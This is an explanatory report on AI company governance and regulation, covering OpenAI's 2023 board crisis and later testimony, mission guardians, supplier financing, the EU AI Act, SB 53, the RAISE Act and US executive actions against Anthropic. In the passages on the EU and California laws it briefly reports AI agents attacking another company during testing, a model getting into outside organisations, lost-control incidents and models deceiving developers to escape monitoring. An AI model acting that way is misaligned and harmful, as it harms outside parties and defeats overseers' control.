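Neither the staff nor Microsoft could easily have won alone. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat credible, and a research team at Microsoft would have been worth much less without OpenAI's researchers.

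### What witnesses said in 2026

Several of these people later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. McCauley said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She said doubts were growing about whether the charity was really overseeing the business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. After the dismissal, she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the staff revolt was partly a campaign by Altman and Brockman, whom the board had just removed.

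According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Three of the four had been among the directors who dismissed him. Altman said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

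This testimony supports the reason the board gave in 2023. But most of it comes from people who lost the dispute, two of whom went on to start competing companies, and the jury never had to decide whether it was true. Murati, by her own account, already thought in the autumn of 2023 that Altman was not always candid with her, yet she signed the letter demanding his return. The 700 signatures therefore don't show that every signer thought the board was wrong about Altman, since some may have signed only because they thought OpenAI would collapse without him.

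Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted a description of Microsoft as "instrumental" both in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. If that is right, Microsoft helped choose the charity's directors even though it had no vote.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company and plans to profit by letting it pollute. Each shareholder may dislike pollution but owns too few shares to affect the result, so might as well take the money. Directors who foresee this will pollute first, to keep the share price high enough to deter bidders. As a remedy, Hart and Zingales suggest giving shareholders less power.

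OpenAI and Anthropic adopted structures to limit shareholders' power, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and computing suppliers are the greater threat. Start-ups rarely have enough cash for scarce engineers and computing, and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay partly in shares. This gives employees and suppliers the same financial interest as ordinary shareholders, but they can also stop the company from operating by withholding their labor or computing.

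Owning shares can give an employee a reason to prefer speed over caution. Suppose a developer is worth $80 billion if it proceeds carefully. If it rushes, it has an equal chance of being worth $200 billion or nothing. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing from the higher value and could lose a job, so caution is the better choice. An engineer who owns 0.01% of the shares has $8 million if the company is careful and an expected $10 million if it rushes. Losing the job matters little when rivals are hiring. The sums at OpenAI were similar. Three months after Altman's return, employees sold shares to Thrive at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

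Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. There is no public sign that Microsoft threatened to do so in November 2023, and it may not have needed to, since the directors knew OpenAI depended on those servers.

The chapter presents its account of those five days as speculation, and it probably overstates the importance of the shares. Shares give staff a reason to want profit, but staff have leverage because they are hard to replace, and engineers paid only a salary could have walked out too. They might have done so out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board never gave them a proper explanation. Employees can also use this leverage to push for caution. Anthropic's founders, for example, left their jobs at OpenAI and set up a rival with a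 stated commitment to safety.

One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. Someone would have to measure safety honestly, and the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. A harder problem is that such awards usually pay out after three years, while the worst effects of today's research might take much longer to appear. Another remedy is to borrow from lenders whose loans turn into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed to abandon it. But few lenders would accept such terms, and AI developers need enormous sums.

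According to Rijo, Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock and its votes if they join a rival. They therefore have to stay to influence the company this way, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave in order to influence theirs.

### The case against mission guardians

Amoral drift is a theory about boards that do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but argue that boards such as OpenAI's can also do too much.

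Fried and Reiter start from a conflict of interest at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies raise money from investors and then let mission guardians, people the investors didn't choose, decide how much profit to give up. A company can pay executives according to its share price, but there is no agreed measure of how far AI benefits humanity, so guardians can't be paid by results. Investors can't vote them out either, because guardians choose their own successors. The usual criticism is that guardians may give in to founders and investors. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also follow their own idea of the mission at investors' expense, and do it so badly that they damage the mission as well. They call this outcome "double trouble" and say it has happened at two of the three companies that have ever had such guardians.

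The first was Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors held nine of 11 board seats and chose their own successors, but had authority only over the social mission, the brand and charitable giving. Unilever, the owner, kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. In 2008, for instance, the directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

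The directors' refusal in 2021 to renew their Israeli partner's licence did far more damage. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. The partner still ended up with permanent rights. Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which limited directors' terms to nine years. The limit removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

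Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the value of investors' stakes, yet Altman still ended up in charge. They add that researchers known for their concern about safety later left to start competitors.

They also explain why the success of some companies with similar owners doesn't count against their argument. A charitable trust controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both owners need profits to pay for their charitable work, so their interests are close to those of other shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation also gains from profits, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable product.

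Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a way to remove the guardians. When they wrote, they believed that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end its trust, though by October the founders and employees may have held that power instead. They accept that guardians who can be dismissed are more likely to do too little. But they don't expect investors to use the switch when humanity is really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism.

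Three cases can't show how often guardians fail. Anthropic hasn't had a crisis, but Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether the kill switch is the reason. Their account of Ben & Jerry's may also blame the directors for too much. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott announcement, and a Reuters headline they cite links its chief executive's departure to a "GSK debacle". The directors didn't lose everything, either. In a settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond growers. (Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

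A more basic problem is that someone else reversed the guardians' decision in both cases. Unilever controlled the Israeli business and could transfer it, while OpenAI's staff could leave. The two boards failed at their missions because they tried to do more than they had the power to carry out. That is a good reason for guardians to be careful about which disputes they take on, but it doesn't show that guardians with more power would also have defeated their own aims.

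OpenAI's directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave no examples of what Altman had misled them about, gave Microsoft, the company's largest investor, almost no warning, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. By the Monday, Sutskever had changed sides. The board might have won under the same rules if it had first found a permanent successor, written down its evidence and spoken to Microsoft.

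Defenders of Fried and Reiter can reply that the design made these mistakes more likely. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the charity's directors were too far from the daily business to sense how staff and Microsoft would react. Fried and Reiter are probably right to doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. But while the company was growing, those directors might also have tolerated a chief executive who misled them.

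A kill switch that let investors remove the board would not have helped OpenAI's mission in 2023. Investors would have faced less danger because they could have acted without waiting for the staff to revolt, but Altman would still have returned and the directors would still have lost their seats. The expectation that investors would hold back in a real emergency is reassuring only if everyone can see the emergency, and a board that protects the mission matters most when the danger is uncertain and the downsides of caution are obvious.

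### What investors can do at OpenAI now

Investors in OpenAI Group have gained a little formal control since 2023. Holders of two-thirds of the votes that don't belong to the Foundation can remove up to a third of the Group's directors in any 12-month period, according to Fried and Reiter.

If votes follow the stakes of October 2025, Microsoft has 27 of the 74 percentage points outside the Foundation, or 36.5%. The other outside shareholders have 63.5%, just short of the two-thirds needed to remove a director, so they can't do it without Microsoft. Microsoft would need support from nearly half of the others' shares to remove one. It would lose its ability to block a removal if new share sales reduced it to less than a third of the stock outside the Foundation.

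Investors could embarrass a director this way but couldn't choose the replacement. Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, but it has no right to appoint a director and has given up its observer seat on the board.

Investors have had more success by setting conditions on new money. The Japanese investment company SoftBank made new funding depend on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit business with a company that had no cap. OpenAI removed the cap. Its leaders also wanted to do so, but Fried and Reiter think SoftBank's condition was at least part of the reason.

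### Suppliers that finance Anthropic

Zinner reported that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company expected its November share sales to raise about $117 billion after costs. That would cover the first year but is about an eighth of the total, so Anthropic will have to pay the rest from revenue or further fundraising.

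Several of Anthropic's suppliers also fund it, with conditions. Google can make funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity, according to Rijo. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips.

In a more unusual arrangement, the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent on computing equipment. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. Over five years, $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, making it a supplier, a lender and a shareholder.

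Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general vote, so these contracts probably give suppliers more influence than their stakes do. But as Zinner points out, having such rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and there is no public sign that one has. Amazon and Google also have good reason to hold back, because they would risk their own stakes and computing sales. Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers too, whereas OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2023.

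Funding conditions can affect a decision even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose Anthropic's board is considering delaying a model for three months. The directors would know before they voted that if the delay made the company miss a revenue target, it could lose access to some of Google's money and still have to pay its computing bills. Amazon's and AMD's conditions instead reward Anthropic for taking on more computing capacity, whether or not it releases a model on time.

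The November share sale weakened some of this pressure. Google paid about $10 billion for stock, which halved the $20 billion in conditional financing it still had to offer. AMD paid $2.5 billion, half of its commitment. Anthropic no longer has to meet targets to get that $12.5 billion. The remaining pressure is harder to assess because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, capacity levels and chip prices in the contracts it published. Outsiders can't tell how long the board could delay a model before the company missed one of Google's targets.

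## What AI laws require of developers

A charter, a trust or a supply contract binds only the parties to it, but a legislature can pass a law that covers every company fitting a description and give a public body the power to enforce it. Meta and SpaceX have no mission guardian, but they have to obey an AI law just as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

AI laws use four tools. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information, such as a summary of its safety tests. Procedural rules require it to take precautions, such as assessing a model's dangers before release. Incident reporting rules require it to tell officials when something has gone wrong. The fourth tool is giving officials the power to restrict or withdraw a model. Without that power, a developer that follows the other rules can usually release whatever it likes.

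### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they offer their models there. All developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

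Companies have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Act leaves the first decision to a company's board and executives, but it lets the Commission reverse that decision.

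The EU also lets employees, contractors, shareholders and board members report suspected breaches to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A director who lost a vote over a dangerous release could therefore take the matter to a regulator with the power to stop the release.

The Commission hasn't yet fined a model developer or ordered a model off the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It was particularly interested in OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack, and in Anthropic because one of its models had got into three outside organisations that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over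 documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The Act may not cover those incidents, because it exempts research and OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing, before the model was on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on it. If it fails, the Commission's strongest powers will apply only once a model is on the market.

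The EU also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results itself.

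### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

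The duty to obey the framework comes closest to changing how a company makes decisions. If a developer's framework promises that a safety committee will review every model before release, skipping the review becomes illegal. But the developer chooses what to promise. It can also weaken the framework, release a model the same week, and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. Because the law punishes broken promises, lawyers have a reason to keep them vague.

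*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check them. The checking is the weaker part. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, but the final law has neither, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The law also gives no official the power to stop a release.

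California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

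Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and share those concerns with directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors information that management might prefer to keep from them, but no new power to act on it. A quarterly report can also arrive too late. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity only weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

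### Why the Hugging Face attack wasn't a reportable incident

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But California said the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify as one, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI's agents could attack another company for two and a half days without OpenAI having to report it because of how the law defines a reportable incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases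 the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

That is a serious flaw because incident reports are mainly useful for warning officials before a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill and signing the narrower one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

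The law still covers some of what happened, because a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around its controls. OpenAI could be liable if it broke its own rules on that risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, separately says OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California hasn't announced a penalty under SB 53 against anyone.

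When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the complaint's title page listed two laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could be far more if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, whereas he can seek only fines for breaches of SB 53's safety rules.

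### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds as SB 53 and much the same duties, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The shorter deadline wouldn't have helped in the Hugging Face case, because New York copied most of California's definition of an incident.

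A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting rules without new legislation, which should make it easier to fix gaps like the one in California. Each large developer must also give the office a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it. OpenAI Group, for example, would have to name the Foundation and Microsoft. The list would help outsiders if the office published it. The Act gives neither the office nor a company's own safety staff a veto over releases. It also appears to have no whistleblower chapter like SB 53's, so employees would depend on New York's general whistleblower law.

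Donald Trump's administration wants one light national standard in place of state laws like these. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by order. Congress has to override it with a federal law, which lawyers call preemption, or a court has to strike it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

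SB 53 remains in force, but it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of its own. A federal law could strengthen oversight if it imposed real duties on developers, or remove most oversight if it only cancelled the states' rules. For now, the federal government influences releases mainly through voluntary testing and export orders.

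### Approval before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. In practice the filing works as a licence, and the regulator had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. The rules have no computing threshold, but exempt research and products not offered to the public in mainland China.

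Chinese officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures set no fines of their own and rely on other laws. The heaviest penalty, 5% of annual turnover, is in the privacy law. Users can complain to the authorities, but the measures give a developer's staff no special protection. China's system clearly changes who decides on a release, but it is a poor model for protecting a developer's mission because much of the assessment concerns whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable.

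### How much the fines could matter

Alphabet's revenue was about $403 billion in 2025. The table compares the largest penalties with that figure.

| Law | Largest penalty for Alphabet | Share of yearly revenue | Time Alphabet takes to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $403 billion = $12.1 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million ÷ $403 billion = 0.0007% | 4 minutes |
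| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million ÷ $403 billion = 0.00025% | 78 seconds |

California would have to prove about 12,000 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine of $12.1 billion for Alphabet. Suppose Alphabet could comply with the law only by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $5 billion. A board that cared only about money would accept the delay if it thought the chance of the maximum EU fine was above 41% ($5 billion ÷ $12.1 billion). It would not accept the delay to avoid a $1 million fine, even if the fine was certain.

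The state laws therefore have to work mostly through disclosure. Published promises can embarrass a company, and prosecutors can compare them with its conduct. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it strictly controlled its tests. This pressure is weaker for incidents, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and gives the public only an anonymised yearly summary.

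### Certified private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes leaving the detailed rules to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that it met a high standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. Several bodies would compete, so that different methods could be tried at once.

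Ball mainly argues that AI changes too fast for legislators and a single regulator to keep up. Rules based on the computing used in training, for example, didn't account for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from later training. Ball would regulate the whole company, including its research and internal models, instead of one model at a time. A private body could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

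Recent experience gives this argument some support. California's definition of an incident was out of date within a year, and the EU's evaluation unit is very small. But it isn't clear that private bodies would have had enough experts either. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed outside audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

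The main objection is that developers would shop for lenient certifiers. Suppose one body wants three more months of tests and another approves the model at once, and both certificates give the same legal protection. If the delay would cost the developer $5 billion, it has a strong reason to pick the second body. The stricter body will lose clients until it relaxes its standards. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

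Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, starting with government oversight of the certifiers. But oversight strong enough to catch a lenient certifier needs officials who can judge the tests themselves, and the shortage of such officials is a large part of the case for private bodies. Because the scheme is voluntary, even an honest certifier can't demand precautions that cost a developer more than the legal protection is worth. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues.)

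Certifiers would be more useful alongside a public regulator that could still halt a release. The government could also assign a certifier to each developer instead of letting developers choose their own. That would remove much of the competition Ball wants, but certifiers would no longer depend on pleasing the companies they check.

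## How the US executive branch influences releases and contracts

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in 2026 Donald Trump's administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to narrow a launch and excluded Anthropic from defence work. It used export rules, its power as a customer, requests for early access and promises negotiated with the companies.

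### Early access to new models

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for testing led by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked every leading developer to do something similar.

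A president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies. The June order therefore instructs only officials. They must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, the law firm Pillsbury says. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

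Trump pulled an earlier version of his AI executive order over concerns that it could make US companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The version he signed includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on AI models authorises mandatory licensing.

The 30 days needn't delay a launch if officials test the model while the developer is still preparing it for release. A 30-day delay would cost about $1.6 billion at the rate of $5 billion for three months. That is 1,600 times California's largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

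### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular product. It covered Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Fable 5, the version open to the public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. An online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models altogether.

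Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. If so, Amazon, a major Anthropic shareholder with no vote, set off the withdrawal of the company's newest models.

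The legal basis was shaky. Export rules normally cover the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the rules "a strained fit". A chatbot user might obtain sensitive answers, but those answers don't exist until the model generates them, and Commerce's own export bureau has said that such potential access isn't a release of technology. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

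Members of Congress asked which regulation Lutnick had used and how Commerce distinguished these models from others (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, too soon for a court to settle the question. It first let approved organisations use Mythos 5. In its letter, Commerce noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The broadcaster DW reported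 that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The government gained a say in Anthropic's later releases, but how much is unknown.

OpenAI agreed to restrict a release without receiving a letter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. Nobody has publicly named a law that required this. OpenAI's closest rival had just lost two models overnight, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

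### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, although the White House was considering making it binding.

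The promises were given deadlines in December. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a standard to audit against. Each company hires its own auditors, so they have the same reason to be lenient as a private regulator that competes for clients. Board scrutiny will also be a weaker check at Meta and SpaceX, where the founder can replace the directors.

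The accord could still matter because a state attorney general can use a company's broken public promises against it, as California's attorney general is trying to do with OpenAI. Any company considering ignoring the accord also knows that the administration has other powers it could use against it.

### Is this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the national security law website Lawfare, argued that the administration now had a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that within weeks of the June order the government had shaped the release of two of the world's most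 powerful models.

Under a licensing system, a company needs approval before it acts, an official can refuse, and going ahead anyway brings a penalty. Lutnick's letter meets all three conditions, at least for foreign users. The GPT-5.6 launch fits less well, because nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had said no.

The disclaimer in the June order is a weaker rebuttal to the licensing label than it looks, because it limits only what the order's own section authorises. It didn't stop Commerce from demanding licences under export law ten days later. Just Security argues more persuasively that the president couldn't lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would have blocked one. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge. It also has good reason not to antagonise officials who will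 see its next model.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could train models to pass a test they had seen. But that doesn't justify hiding the terms, such as who approves a developer's partners or what happens to a developer that declines. Without those terms, the public can't check the claim that the framework is voluntary.

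What happened in June can fairly be called "de facto licensing" but not a "system", because a proper licensing law would publish its thresholds, apply them to every developer and allow appeals. Transformer called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to use the models. Transformer also said it was hard to tell whether safety was the motive, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

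### Anthropic's limits on military use

That dispute was over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks a target by itself. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it could enforce these limits only through the contract.

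In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

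The Pentagon's main argument was that suppliers should not control its decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Officials also doubted that Claude would work when they needed it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

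Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

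More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times as large. Most of the government's leverage came from other customers, who didn't want to risk their own federal contracts.

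### Two designations, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The laws define such a risk in slightly different words, and that difference largely explains why only one designation survived.

| | First designation | Second designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
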